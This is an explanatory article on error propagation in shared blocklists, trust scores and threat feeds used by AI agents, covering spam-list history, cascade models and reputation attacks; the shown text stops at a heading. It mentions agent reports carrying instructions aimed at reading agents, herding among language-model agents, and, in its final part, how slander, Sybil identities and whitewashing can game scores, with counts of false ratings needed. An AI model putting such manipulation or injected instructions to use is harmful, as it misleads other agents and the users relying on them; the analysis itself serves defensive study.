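# Error propagation when AI agents share blocklists and reputation signals

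## How shared blocklists, trust scores and threat feeds work

Shared blocklists, trust scores and threat feeds let many parties pool their judgments about what to avoid and what to trust. Mail administrators have used them against spam since 1997. AI agents have begun to use them too. These are programs in which a language model plans a task and calls other software to carry it out.

An agent assembling a dataset of candidate superconducting materials needs to convert some units and finds a conversion tool on a community-run server. Because it has never used the tool, it first sends the tool's identifier to a shared service, which returns a score and written comments from agents that used the tool earlier. The agent decides to use the tool and afterwards files its own rating. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with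 this task and presents Cairn, a service that works this way. The agent avoids the risk of testing an unknown tool without any information, but it also relies on any mistakes in the earlier reports.

The main reason for an agent to ask others is that it will only ever try a tiny fraction of the available skills and tools, so most of those it meets will be new to it. Many agents extend what they can do with skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites two crawls of a single marketplace, which found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. By August 2026, Chard and colleagues put the number on public marketplaces in the millions, alongside tens of thousands of tools on thousands of servers. Installing a skill means copying its folder to where the agent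 looks for skills, and the agent trusts it by default.

A blocklist is a published list of entities to refuse or distrust. The older term is "blacklist", and some software uses "denylist". The operator runs the list, and a subscriber imports it and acts on it.

### The life of an entry

Spam blocklists have the longest documented history. In 1997 the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie started a list of network addresses that had sent them spam. Other network managers wanted the list, so Rand and Vixie began distributing it through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) describes the format that most later lists share.

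A blocklist entry begins with an observation. Spamhaus, a large blocklist operator, uses automated tools to monitor traffic at working mail servers and spam traps, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. A spam trap is an address that no person uses, so any mail it receives is unsolicited.

Next the operator decides whether the observation merits a listing. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) leaves the criteria to each operator, as long as the operator publishes them. The criteria vary a good deal. Some operators list a whole range of addresses based on evidence about a few of them, and some have made "spite listings" of people who insulted them. Lewis and Sergeant see nothing inherently wrong even with spite listings, provided the operator discloses the practice.

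Suppose the operator of a list at bad.example.com decides to list the address 192.0.2.99. It publishes a DNS record under the name 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. When a machine at that address tries to deliver mail, the receiving server does the following:

1. It takes the sender's address and reverses the order of the four numbers. (DNS names run from the specific to the general, numerical addresses the other way round.)
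2. It appends the name of the list and looks up the result in the DNS.
3. If an answer comes back, by convention 127.0.0.2, the sender is on the list and the server rejects the message. A second record can hold the reason, which the server passes on in its error message.
4. If the DNS reports that no such name exists, the server tries its next list or accepts the message.

The answer 127.0.0.2 is a code, not the address of a real machine. Levine requires mail servers to treat any answer as a listing, so the scheme can fail even when the list is accurate. Some internet providers redirect failed lookups to a page of advertising, so every "not found" becomes an answer and the mail server rejects all mail. A misspelt list name sends the query to someone else's domain, with the same result. Spamhaus also returns special codes for errors such as too many queries, and a server that follows Levine's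 rule exactly will mistake these for listings. The usual safeguard is to look up two test addresses, since every working list must contain 127.0.0.2 and must never contain 127.0.0.1.

Small sites query the list for each message. Large ones copy the whole list to their own machines, and with Spamhaus' data feed they synchronise it every few minutes. Servers also cache recent answers for a period the operator sets, from minutes for a list of active spam sources to several days for one that changes slowly.

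The last stage is delisting, the removal of an entry by expiry, by appeal or by the operator's own correction. Lewis and Sergeant want operators to answer removal requests within two days, or seven at most. For automated lists they favour removal with no questions asked, because a good detector will relist a real offender almost immediately. They have also seen error rates on some automated lists rise with the time since the last detection, which supports short expiry times. When a detector malfunctions, the operator should remove every entry it produced. Delisting takes effect for the sender only once subscribers' caches and copies update.

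A threat feed for agents passes through much the same stages. MoltThreats is a feed that agents can install from ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the agent software OpenClaw. According to ClawHub's *MoltThreats* page, an agent files a report with a description, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a rule for other agents to follow. The service merges duplicates and requires that several agents observe the same behaviour, and human maintainers review what remains. Subscribing agents fetch the feed every 48 hours and write its rules into a local policy file, which they consult before they install a skill, call a tool or open a network connection. Each entry has an expiry date and a flag for withdrawal. One sample rule blocks any skill that has "weather" in its name and requests access to credentials. This would block a credential-stealing skill posing as a weather service, but also a legitimate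 weather skill that needs a key for its forecast provider. If the maintainers withdrew the rule, an agent on the 48-hour schedule could keep enforcing it for up to two days.

### What an entry asserts

Blocklists are one of several kinds of shared record, and people often use one kind as if it were another.

| Record | What an entry asserts | What the subscriber does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The entity meets the operator's criteria for refusal | Refuses it, or counts the entry against it |
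| Allowlist | The operator vouches for the entity | Accepts it, often without further checks |
| Trust score | Past reports about the entity add up to this number | Ranks it, limits its access, or decides how closely to check its work |
| Threat feed | Somebody reported this address, file or tool as a suspected threat | Turns the reports into rules or alerts |
| Revocation list | The issuer no longer stands behind a certificate that has not yet expired | Stops relying on the certificate |

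When an issuer revokes a website's security certificate, for example, it takes back its own statement, which it has the authority to do. A blocklist entry is closer to an opinion about somebody else, which is how Lewis and Sergeant describe it.

Correct entries can still do damage if a subscriber misreads them. Spamhaus publishes a Policy Block List of IP addresses that should not send mail directly to the internet, many of them home broadband connections. A listing does not imply wrongdoing, so a website that used the list to block visitors would lock out many legitimate users. Spamhaus warns against this use.

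Trust scores can be misread in a similar way because one number covers many kinds of work. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) imagine an agent that has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. A newer agent has completed only 50 debugging tasks, at 88%, but also 30 security audits, at 85%, which human experts checked. If a client needs an audit of a contract that controls $10 million, a single overall score will probably favour the first agent, even though every report behind that score is true and the second agent is the better choice. Chishti and colleagues propose keeping a separate record for each type of work and weighting each report by how rigorously the work was checked.

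### False positives, false negatives and who pays

A false positive is a harmless entity that a list or score marks as harmful. A false negative is a harmful entity that it misses. Both terms assume that someone could determine whether an entity is harmful, which is harder for agent skills than for spam. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report that three marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8%, 23.0% and 6.0% of the skills on offer. They then compared flagged skills with the software projects around them in 2,887 cases, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This suggests a great many false positives, though a skill that fits its project isn't necessarily safe, and Holzbauer and colleagues offer their measure as an aid to triage. Some cases may have no settled answer. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) puts security-testing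 tools that are offensive by design in a separate class, because whether they count as "malicious" depends on context.

Missed threats and false positives mostly harm different parties. When a list misses a spammer or a hostile tool, the subscriber receives the spam or has a password stolen, and has good reason to complain or change lists. A false positive mostly hurts the listed party, which has no contract with the list's operator and may never have heard of it. The subscriber also loses a message it wanted or a tool that would have worked, but it seldom finds out. Operators therefore hear more about missed threats than about false positives.

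There is also little accountability for blocks. Lewis and Sergeant point out that a list without subscribers blocks nothing, and they hold the subscriber who chose to use the list responsible for the consequences. On this view, the operator has only published an opinion. A blocked sender therefore faces two parties who can each blame the other. Some operators have demanded fees or donations for delisting, which Lewis and Sergeant liken to a protection racket.

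When a mail server rejects a message during delivery, the sender gets a notice with the reason and can then look up the listing and appeal. A tool's developer gets no such notice when an agent skips the tool. Under the MoltThreats instructions, the agent should stop and report the matching threat to its user, not to the developer, who may notice only that fewer agents call the tool.

### Three ways of sharing

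The simplest arrangement is to obey one operator's list. Levine describes this as entrusting part of one's server to whoever runs the list. The operator's mistakes reach every subscriber at about the same time, and popular spam lists have tens of thousands of subscribing sites. Several operators have closed down by listing the entire internet to force subscribers to stop querying them, and servers that still used the list then rejected all mail. In another case, an abandoned list's domain name passed to a new owner, whose settings returned an answer to every query. Holzbauer and colleagues found the same weakness in skill marketplaces, where 121 skills still pointed to seven abandoned code repositories that a stranger could take over.

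Using several lists spreads a server's reliance across them, but its error rates depend on how it combines the results. Mail servers commonly check one list after another and reject the message at the first match. One mistaken listing is then enough to block a sender, so each additional list adds its own false positives as well as correct detections. A server can instead add up weighted scores or require several lists to agree, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

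Requiring lists to agree works poorly when they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub. VirusTotal pools the results of about seventy antivirus engines, a second scanner searches for risky patterns in code and text, and SkillSpector assesses what a skill's instructions would have an agent do. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and just 0.69% of the whole collection was flagged by all three. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills that the registry rated malicious, so a rule requiring flags from all three scanners would have let through at least 192 of them. The registry's ratings are automated and have not been confirmed by humans. On ClawHub, VirusTotal rates MoltThreats itself benign, while OpenClaw's own scan rates it suspicious.

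In the third arrangement, operators copy entries into their own lists, which can multiply a mistake. Suppose one operator lists a harmless tool after a single bad report, and a second operator copies the entry. A third sees that both lists agree and adds the tool with some confidence. All three listings have the same origin, meaning the first observation or claim from which the later copies descend. Corroboration would require a second, independent origin. If the first operator delists the tool, the other two entries stay until somebody checks them, and by then they may look like grounds for relisting it.

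Copying is already routine among agent registries. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that connects agents to tools, and its official registry lists the servers that offer them. Users can flag a server as spam or malware, and the maintainers can then denylist it and remove it retroactively, according to Model Context Protocol's *Introducing the MCP Registry*. Downstream marketplaces keep their own copies of the registry. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* says they are expected to fetch updates about once an hour, recommends that they keep each server's status current, and notes that they "may prefer to remove" deleted servers. A marketplace that doesn't update statuses will keep offering a server after the registry has removed it as malware. This error is a false negative, whereas an outdated copy of a blocklist produces false positives by continuing to block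 entries that have since been cleared.

### What changes when the subscribers are agents

Email blocklists offer much relevant experience, but agents differ from mail servers in ways that affect how errors spread, including speed. Nullcone, a threat-sharing service for agents, claims in its tool description that a newly submitted indicator reaches all subscribed agents "instantly", according to Drio's *Nullcone Threat Intelligence MCP server* listing. MoltThreats is slower because human reviewers check reports before they enter the feed. This review delays warnings about real threats, but it can stop false reports before they reach other agents.

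The messages also differ in content. A DNS answer is a short code with a fixed meaning. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identifies free-form communication, in place of rigidly defined interfaces, as a characteristic of modern systems of agents. An agent's report may contain a paragraph of prose that each receiving agent interprets in its own way, and the prose can be vague, mistaken or contain instructions aimed at the agents reading it.

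Spamhaus runs its own detectors, whereas many agent services accept reports from any account. MoltThreats limits each access key to 20 reports a day, but this does little to stop an attacker who can easily get more keys. In most open systems, one party can easily create many accounts that appear to belong to different parties, known as Sybil identities. For example, *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study that found reputation scores very cheap to manipulate in ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain.

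Honest agents can make the same mistakes because many of them run on the same few language models. In the ClawHub data that Koc and colleagues released, a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote the final verdict on 99.6% of the skills. If that model tends to misread a certain kind of harmless instruction as an attack, it will do so throughout the registry, and a thousand separate agents built on it may file matching complaints. Even though no agent copied another, these complaints would carry much less information than a thousand independent ones. The effective number of reports, meaning the number of independent reports that would carry the same information, might be closer to one.

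## What probability models predict when honest lists are pooled

A shared list can spread mistakes even when everyone who reports to it is honest and competent. Suppose a marketplace offers 10,000 tools, of which 100 are malicious, and five detectors check every tool. Each detector catches 80% of the malicious tools and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented and favor the detectors. Each detector would flag under 3% of all tools, while every marketplace scanner in Holzbauer and colleagues' study flagged a larger share.

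A subscriber that relies on one detector blocks 80 malicious tools and 198 harmless ones (2% of 9,900). About seven in ten of the blocked tools are harmless because harmless tools outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1, so even a 2% error rate among them produces many wrong flags.

With five detectors, the result depends on how the subscriber combines them and on whether they make their mistakes separately.

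| Rule for blocking a tool | Malicious tools blocked, of 100 | Harmless tools blocked, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One detector flags it | 80 | 198 |
| Any of five independent detectors flags it | practically 100 | 951 |
| At least two of five independent detectors flag it | 99 | 38 |
| At least three of five independent detectors flag it | 94 | about 1 |
| At least three of five flag it, but four copy the first | 80 | 198 |

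A mail server blocks on any flag when it checks one list after another and rejects at the first match. Under that rule, a harmless tool gets through only if all five detectors pass it, which has a probability of 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. The rule blocks the other 9.6%, or 951 harmless tools, but it catches nearly every malicious tool, since the chance that all five detectors miss one is about 1 in 3,000.

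Requiring three flags works far better. Five detectors can form ten different groups of three, and the chance that all three in a given group flag a harmless tool while the other two detectors pass it is 0.02³ × 0.98². Multiplying by ten and adding the much smaller chances of four or five wrong flags gives 0.0078%, which is less than one tool in 9,900. Compared with a subscriber who blocks on any flag, one who requires three misses about six more malicious tools but avoids about 950 false positives.

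That improvement depends entirely on the detectors making independent errors. If the other four detectors copy the first, three flags are no more reliable than one. The subscriber again blocks 198 harmless tools and misses 20 malicious ones, but each of the 198 now has five flags.

Five votes against a tool are much stronger evidence if they are independent than if they are copies of one flag. A flag is 40 times as likely on a malicious tool as on a harmless one (80% against 2%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds of malice by 40. From starting odds of 1 to 99, five independent flags raise the odds to about a million to one, while five copies of one flag raise them only to 40 to 99, or a 29% chance. Someone who sees only the number of votes can't tell which case applies.

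Even a little copying can cause most of the mistaken blocks. Suppose the other four detectors copy the first on a random tenth of the tools and work independently on the rest. The three-flag rule then blocks about 20 harmless tools instead of one, and nearly all of them come from the copied tenth.

### How much a set of correlated reports is worth

Agents that run on the same language model can make the same mistakes without copying. So can agents that share a collection of documents, an upstream tool or a text that another model generated, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A standard formula converts n such reports, whose errors have an average correlation r, into an effective number of independent ones:

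effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each report has error variance v (a measure of how widely its errors scatter), the average of n independent reports has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance rises to (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r), because the shared part of the errors doesn't cancel out. Dividing v by this larger variance gives the number of independent reports whose average would be equally precise.

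Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent reports, and a hundred are worth 1.98. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is 2. With a correlation of 0.1, ten reports are worth 5.3 and a hundred are worth 9.2, with a limit of 10. At a correlation of 1, any number of reports is worth one. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits for sources that estimate a quantity with correlated errors.

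This version of the formula assumes that errors are normally distributed and that all reports have the same variance and the same correlation with each other. But reports about tools are often just "harmful" or "harmless", and some pairs of reporters have much more in common than others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to the yes/no errors of nine AI judges and checked the result with a second method that doesn't assume equal correlations. The two methods gave 2.18 and 2.16 effective votes.

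*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives exact values for a case closer to a blocklist. Each report is a yes or no that is right 65% of the time, and three reports from the same source agree. Together, the three carry the weight of 1.70 independent reports when their correlation is 0.3, and 1.27 when it is 0.6. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36, which is slightly too high. Counting each source only once is exact when the later reports are pure copies, but it can throw away evidence when each adds a partly fresh observation, as in this case.

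The formula is easy to misuse, because r has to be the correlation between the detectors' errors, not between their verdicts. In the marketplace example, the verdicts of the five independent detectors have a correlation of 0.22 because all five tend to flag the tools that really are malicious. Using 0.22 as r would make the five detectors appear equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models were equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations, but it derives this from the spread of their raw answers, so part of the apparent dependence may be correct agreement. Measuring r properly requires a set of tools whose true status is known.

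False positives can also rise sharply while the effective number stays fairly high. When the detectors copied on a tenth of the tools, r was 0.1 and the five detectors were equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, but wrong listings under the three-flag rule rose from fewer than one to about 20. The formula describes the precision of an average, whereas the three-flag rule works only if wrong flags very rarely coincide, and a small shared cause makes them coincide much more often. The effective number is therefore a better guide for trust scores, which average many reports, than for rules that count votes.

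### When agents can see what earlier agents decided

In the marketplace example, every detector examines each tool without seeing the others' verdicts, but agents that consult a shared record act one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones did. An agent may then do best to ignore its own check and follow the others. Economists call this an information cascade. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) introduced the idea independently.

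The simplest version in the latter paper can be restated for tools. A tool is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Each agent runs its own check, which is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. The agent sees whether earlier agents blocked or allowed the tool, but not the results of their checks. When the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own check.

1. The first agent has nothing else to go on, so it follows its own check, and its decision reveals the result.
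2. The second agent knows the result of two checks. If they agree, it follows both. If they conflict, the evidence is balanced and it goes by its own. Either way its decision also reveals its check.
3. If the first two agents both blocked the tool, the third knows of two checks against it. Even if its own check clears the tool, the evidence is two to one for blocking, so it blocks.
4. The fourth agent can work out that the third would have blocked regardless, and learns nothing from its decision. It is in the same position as the third and also blocks, as does every agent after it.

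If the first two agents disagree, their checks cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. Each pair of agents therefore has three possible outcomes: both are right, with probability p²; both are wrong, with probability q²; or they disagree and the process restarts, with probability 2pq. Restarts don't favour either side, so the chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is

q² / (p² + q²)

If each check is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the chance that a cascade is wrong is 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%. That chance falls to 5.9% at p = 0.8 and rises to 31% at p = 0.6. Cascades also start early. At p = 0.7, the chance that none has started after ten agents is only 1.3%.

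An agent acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and following others lowers that rate. But in a cascade, the 101st agent gains no more from its predecessors than the third did, so the group leaves most of its information unused. A majority vote among 101 independent checks of the same accuracy would be wrong less than one time in 10,000.

The 15.5% figure depends on how agents break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues had them toss a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 24.7%, because the second agent's decision no longer reliably reveals the result of its check. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later research, concludes that a little overconfidence can help, because an agent that trusts its own check slightly too much contributes information that later agents can use.

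Assuming an even chance of harm makes sense for a tool already under suspicion, but most tools in the marketplace are harmless. Suppose agents decide in sequence about those 10,000 tools, using checks as accurate as the five detectors, and block any tool that they think has more than a 5% chance of being malicious. If the first agent's check wrongly flags a tool, that chance rises to 29%, and the agent blocks it. Even if the second agent's check clears the tool, the chance is still 7.6%, so the second agent blocks it too, as does every later agent. All 198 harmless tools that the first agent flags therefore stay blocked.

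If agents instead block a tool only when the chance that it is malicious exceeds 20%, they all accept the 20 malicious tools that the first agent missed. Once the first agent has allowed a tool, a flag from the second agent's check raises the chance that it is malicious only to 7.6%, so the second agent allows it too, as do all later agents. The same checks can therefore lead agents to converge on false positives when the blocking threshold is low and on false negatives when it is high.

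Influential early reporters increase the group's error rate. Suppose the first agent's check is right 71% of the time, everyone else's is right 70% of the time, and everyone knows this. The second agent defers to the first whenever they disagree, and all later agents do the same. The group's long-run error rate rises from 15.5% to 29% because every agent follows the first agent's verdict. According to the 2021 review, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority to avoid this problem. A shared feed can create the same problem by publishing the best-known scanner's verdict first.

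### What breaks a cascade

In a long cascade, a thousand agents may be blocking a tool because of only two checks. If someone publishes one more check of ordinary accuracy that clears the tool, the balance falls to one check against it, and the next agent whose own check also clears the tool will allow it. In the version with coin tosses, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a slightly less accurate public result can be enough. They also calculated the effect of occasional public results over a sequence of 1,000 agents whose checks were right 75% of the time. With no public results, the agents ended in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public result raised this to 86%, and an average of ten raised it to 98%.

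An agent with a more accurate check can also go against a cascade. When p = 0.7, its check must be right more than about 84% of the time to outweigh the two checks behind the cascade. Agents can also abandon a cascade when the tool may have changed, because old evidence then counts for less. In one example in the paper, there is a 5% chance that the right choice has changed after 100 decisions, but the cascade reverses a little over 9% of the time. A new release of a tool could therefore lead agents to change their minds about it even if the update altered nothing important.

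The most thorough remedy is to publish the results of agents' checks along with their decisions. Agents in a cascade keep running checks, but no other agent sees the results. If every agent could see all earlier results, later evidence would eventually correct an early mistake. A threat feed that distributes only a rule to block a tool discards these results, but it could preserve them by including each reporter's findings.

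Finer scores help too, although adding only one option can backfire. In a model from the 2021 review, agents choose a number between 0 and 1. The truth is either 0 or 1, and the penalty is the square of the distance from it. With p = 0.7 and only the two extremes available, the first agent follows its check, at an expected penalty of 0.3. If it can also choose 0.5, it does so whatever its check shows, because the expected penalty is only 0.25. Its choice then gives later agents no information about its check, so they all choose 0.5 too. With five options, the eventual error drops sharply. By this logic, a registry that adds a "caution" label between "allow" and "block" might get less information from its agents.

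Permanent cascades also require that no check is ever close to conclusive. If agents sometimes get extremely strong evidence, the group eventually reaches the right answer, though it may take a very long time. For tools, probably only evidence of harm can be that strong. An agent may catch a tool sending a password to a stranger, which is nearly conclusive, but no single successful use proves that a tool is safe. The group is therefore more likely to discover that a wrongly trusted tool is harmful than that a wrongly blocked one is safe.

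In Banerjee's model, people instead choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which brings any reward. Some people have no information, and the rest have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless. A near miss brings no reward, so copying someone's exact choice can be better than choosing anything close to it. An agent picking one conversion tool out of hundreds is in a similar position. Each early pick attracts imitators, and the group may settle on a poor tool even though some members had information about a better one.

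Both models assume that agents weigh evidence perfectly, but language models do not. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested 13 language models on a task adapted from an experiment with human listeners. Agents chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group worked without seeing recommendations, while 16 other groups saw a running count of them. Eight of those 16 groups also saw the most recommended songs listed first. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' recommendations in these eight groups predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to the independent group did.

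Human listeners in the original experiment gradually corrected early mistakes in 15 of 16 groups. Among the language models, correction was inconsistent and averaged about zero when the list ranked songs by popularity. Models with higher scores on a general capability index followed the crowd less, so newer models may do better. The comparison with people is only approximate, because Hashemi and colleagues used lyrics and the human experiment used audio. Choosing songs also has no correct answer, and every group contained copies of a single model. The experiment with language models shows that visible counts can influence what a group of agents chooses, but it doesn't measure how often agents would wrongly block a tool.

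### Reports that travel in circles

In a cascade, agents interpret earlier decisions correctly and still go wrong. Pooling can also fail because agents count the same evidence twice.

Two agents, A and B, might publish their assessments and read each other's. If A's check flags a tool, the arithmetic used for the five detectors gives a 29% chance that the tool is malicious. B has never used the tool, so it adopts A's assessment and publishes it as its own. A then mistakes B's report for a second, independent flag and multiplies the odds by 40 again, which raises its estimate to 94%. When B adds A's new assessment to its own earlier one, its estimate reaches 99.8%, even though nobody has looked at the tool since the first check.

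DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, modeled people with persuasion bias, the failure to allow for repetition in what one hears. In their model, a person's influence on the group therefore depends on how well connected that person is, as well as on how accurate.

When operators pool their scores, a well-connected operator's mistake can shift the result more than anyone else's, even if its information is no better. Suppose five operators each score a tool from 0 (harmless) to 100 (harmful). One is a hub that reads the other four, and each of those four reads only the hub. In every round, each operator replaces its score with the plain average of its own score and the ones it reads. If one operator mistakenly starts at 100 and the other four start at 0, the average of the starting scores is 20. When the mistake comes from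 an outer operator, all five scores eventually settle at about 15. When it comes from the hub, they settle at about 38, because the hub's score keeps returning to it through the others.

Loops also make entries hard to remove. Suppose two operators import each other's blocklists every hour and drop imported entries only when the other side has dropped them. The first lists a harmless tool by mistake, and the second imports the entry. When the first operator deletes it, the next import brings it back from the second. The entry can stay on both lists indefinitely unless both operators remove it before the next exchange or each records which entries it imported and from where.

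Agents that pass summaries to one another are particularly prone to counting one origin several times, because a summary often leaves out where its claims came from. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes groups of agents that all read the same feed. Their acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% whether they decided by majority vote or deferred to a judge, even though the judge could see the original material. The paper suggests that agents record which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. Later agents could use this record to identify the origin of each report and avoid counting it again.

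### The evidence trap

Better counting cannot help if no new evidence arrives. Once agents block a tool, they stop using it, so they can no longer learn from experience that the block was a mistake. This evidence trap differs from a cascade, in which agents still have unpublished checks that could correct the error.

Research on learning calls the same problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used it to explain why people and organisations can appear averse to risk and change. Someone who repeats whatever worked and avoids whatever failed gets an unbalanced sample of experience. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this causes bias because learners keep choosing the options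 they overrate, and so discover the mistake, but avoid the options they underrate, and so don't correct it.

When agents share a trust score, one early failure can make all of them abandon a reliable tool. Suppose a tool works 90% of the time, and agents use it only while at least 70% of the reports about it are good. If the first failure comes on the first, second or third use, the score falls to 0%, 50% or 67% respectively, and nobody tries the tool again. Agents therefore keep using the tool after three uses only if all three succeed, and the probability of that is 0.9³, or 73%. They permanently abandon at least 27% of such tools, although each tool's score would settle near 90% with enough reports.

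A tool that works only half the time may get through this early stage by luck, but agents will then keep using it, and its score will fall until they stop. Errors against a tool therefore persist, unlike errors in its favour, which further use corrects.

Without a shared score, an agent that had a bad first experience would abandon the tool, but others would keep using it and some would learn that it usually works. Pooling removes these unplanned checks. The more closely subscribers follow the same list, the fewer of them test whether its entries are correct.

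The bias can appear without a complete block, because Denrell extends the argument to learners who merely choose an apparently inferior option less often. A score that only affects ranking therefore produces a milder form of the same bias. If agents send a low-rated tool a tenth of the calls they otherwise would, the reports needed to correct its rating will take ten times as long to accumulate.

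How hard it is to correct a mistaken listing depends on the kind of evidence behind it. A blocked mail sender usually keeps sending, and a server can keep observing its behaviour while refusing its messages. A scanner that reads a tool's code can read it again after the tool is listed. But a trust score built from experience gets new evidence only when an agent calls the tool. Short expiry times, which Lewis and Sergeant recommend for automated spam lists, give agents a chance to try listed tools again, but they also let agents call some tools that really are malicious.

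## What theory says about deliberate manipulation

The models so far assume that every reporter is honest. But someone who wants agents to avoid a rival's tool, or to install a malicious one, can file false reports. Most of the theory on such attacks grew out of online auctions and file-sharing networks in the early 2000s. It applies fairly well to agents because it deals with how scores are calculated and how hard it is to obtain an identity, whoever the raters are.

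### Five kinds of manipulation

| Manipulation | What the attacker does | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slander | Files false negative reports about someone else | Agents avoid a rival, or a scanner that would expose the attacker | An account, and its credibility if anyone checks |
| False praise | Files false positive reports about itself or an ally | More users, or more access for a malicious tool | The same, plus complaints from users it misled |
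| Sybil identities | Runs many identities that pose as separate parties | More weight for slander or praise | The price of one identity times the number needed |
| Reputation laundering | Mixes honest reports with false ones | The false reports carry a trusted reporter's weight | The work of being honest most of the time |
| Whitewashing | Drops a name with a bad record and returns under a new one | A clean record | A new identity, and whatever treatment newcomers get |

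The seller of a unit-conversion tool could use all five. It reports failures of a rival tool that never happened and praises its own. Because one account carries little weight, the seller opens 200 and has them rate a few dozen unrelated tools accurately so that the service trusts them. If the service detects this and blocks the tool, the seller publishes it again under another name.

Slander of a tool is likely to last longer than false praise, because agents that avoid the tool can't find out that it works.

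### How many false ratings it takes

On a scale without limits, a single rating can move a mean to any value. If 100 agents give a tool an average of 0.9, one more rating of −90 brings the mean to zero. A service that averaged agents' reported dollar losses would have this weakness.

The median, which is the middle value when the ratings are in order, is much harder to manipulate. If 100 honest agents rate a tool between 0.8 and 1, an attacker can add 99 zeros and the median will still be at least 0.8. With 101 zeros, it drops to 0. When ratings are simply good or bad, the median amounts to a majority vote, and honest bad ratings help the attacker. If a tool has 60 good ratings and 40 bad ones, an attacker needs to add only 21 false bad ratings to make the majority bad.

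Taking the median also discards rare but accurate warnings. A tool that steals a password from one user in a hundred would keep a perfect median rating if only the victims complained.

Most services limit ratings to a fixed range, which raises the number of false ratings an attacker needs. Suppose a tool has n ratings between 0 and 1 with a mean of m, and the attacker wants to lift the mean to a threshold t. The existing ratings add up to nm. After k false ratings of 1, the mean is (nm + k)/(n + k). Setting this to at least t and solving for k gives

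k ≥ n(t − m) / (1 − t)

A bad tool with 100 ratings averaging 0.4 therefore needs 100 false ratings to reach 0.7, and 500 to reach 0.9. If the scale had a higher maximum, that maximum would replace the 1 in the denominator and the attacker would need fewer false ratings.

The same steps give the number of zeros that will drag a good tool down to a threshold:

k ≥ n(m − t) / t

Suppose a tool's mean rating is 0.9 and agents reject tools whose mean is below 0.7. A tool with 10,000 ratings can withstand 2,857 zeros, but one with 100 ratings falls below the threshold after 29, and one with three ratings falls after a single zero. An attacker who needs k zeros must pay for k identities, so slander is cheapest against new tools, which have few ratings.

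### A sudden change at parity

If every honest rater gives a good tool 1 and every slanderer gives it 0, its mean score is h/(h + s), where h is the number of honest ratings and s the number of slanders. The score falls gradually as slanders are added, but a subscriber that blocks anything below 0.5 keeps allowing the tool until slanders outnumber honest ratings. With 1,000 honest ratings, 999 slanders leave the score at 0.50025, so the tool stays available. Two more slanders lower it to 0.49975, and every subscriber with that cut-off blocks the tool.

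A service that monitors only for wrongly blocked tools would not detect such an attack until it succeeded. If subscribers used different cut-offs, they would start blocking at different points, so the damage would be more gradual and perhaps easier to notice.

Slanderers need half of the ratings only in the defender's best case. If the tool works 90% of the time and honest agents report this accurately, its score is 0.9 times the honest share of the ratings. Slanderers then need only 44% of the ratings to push the score below a cut-off of 0.5, and about 22% for a cut-off of 0.7. A higher cut-off protects a subscriber better against false praise but makes it easier to turn the subscriber against a good tool.

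Attackers who know how a reputation score is calculated can work out in advance how their actions will change it. Christiano (2016) writes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems are protected only by keeping their algorithms secret, avoiding high-stakes uses or using side information to spot malicious users. Secrecy seems a weak defence for an agent registry, because an attacker can list a harmless tool, rate it from several accounts and watch how the score changes.

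### Why fake identities are hard to exclude

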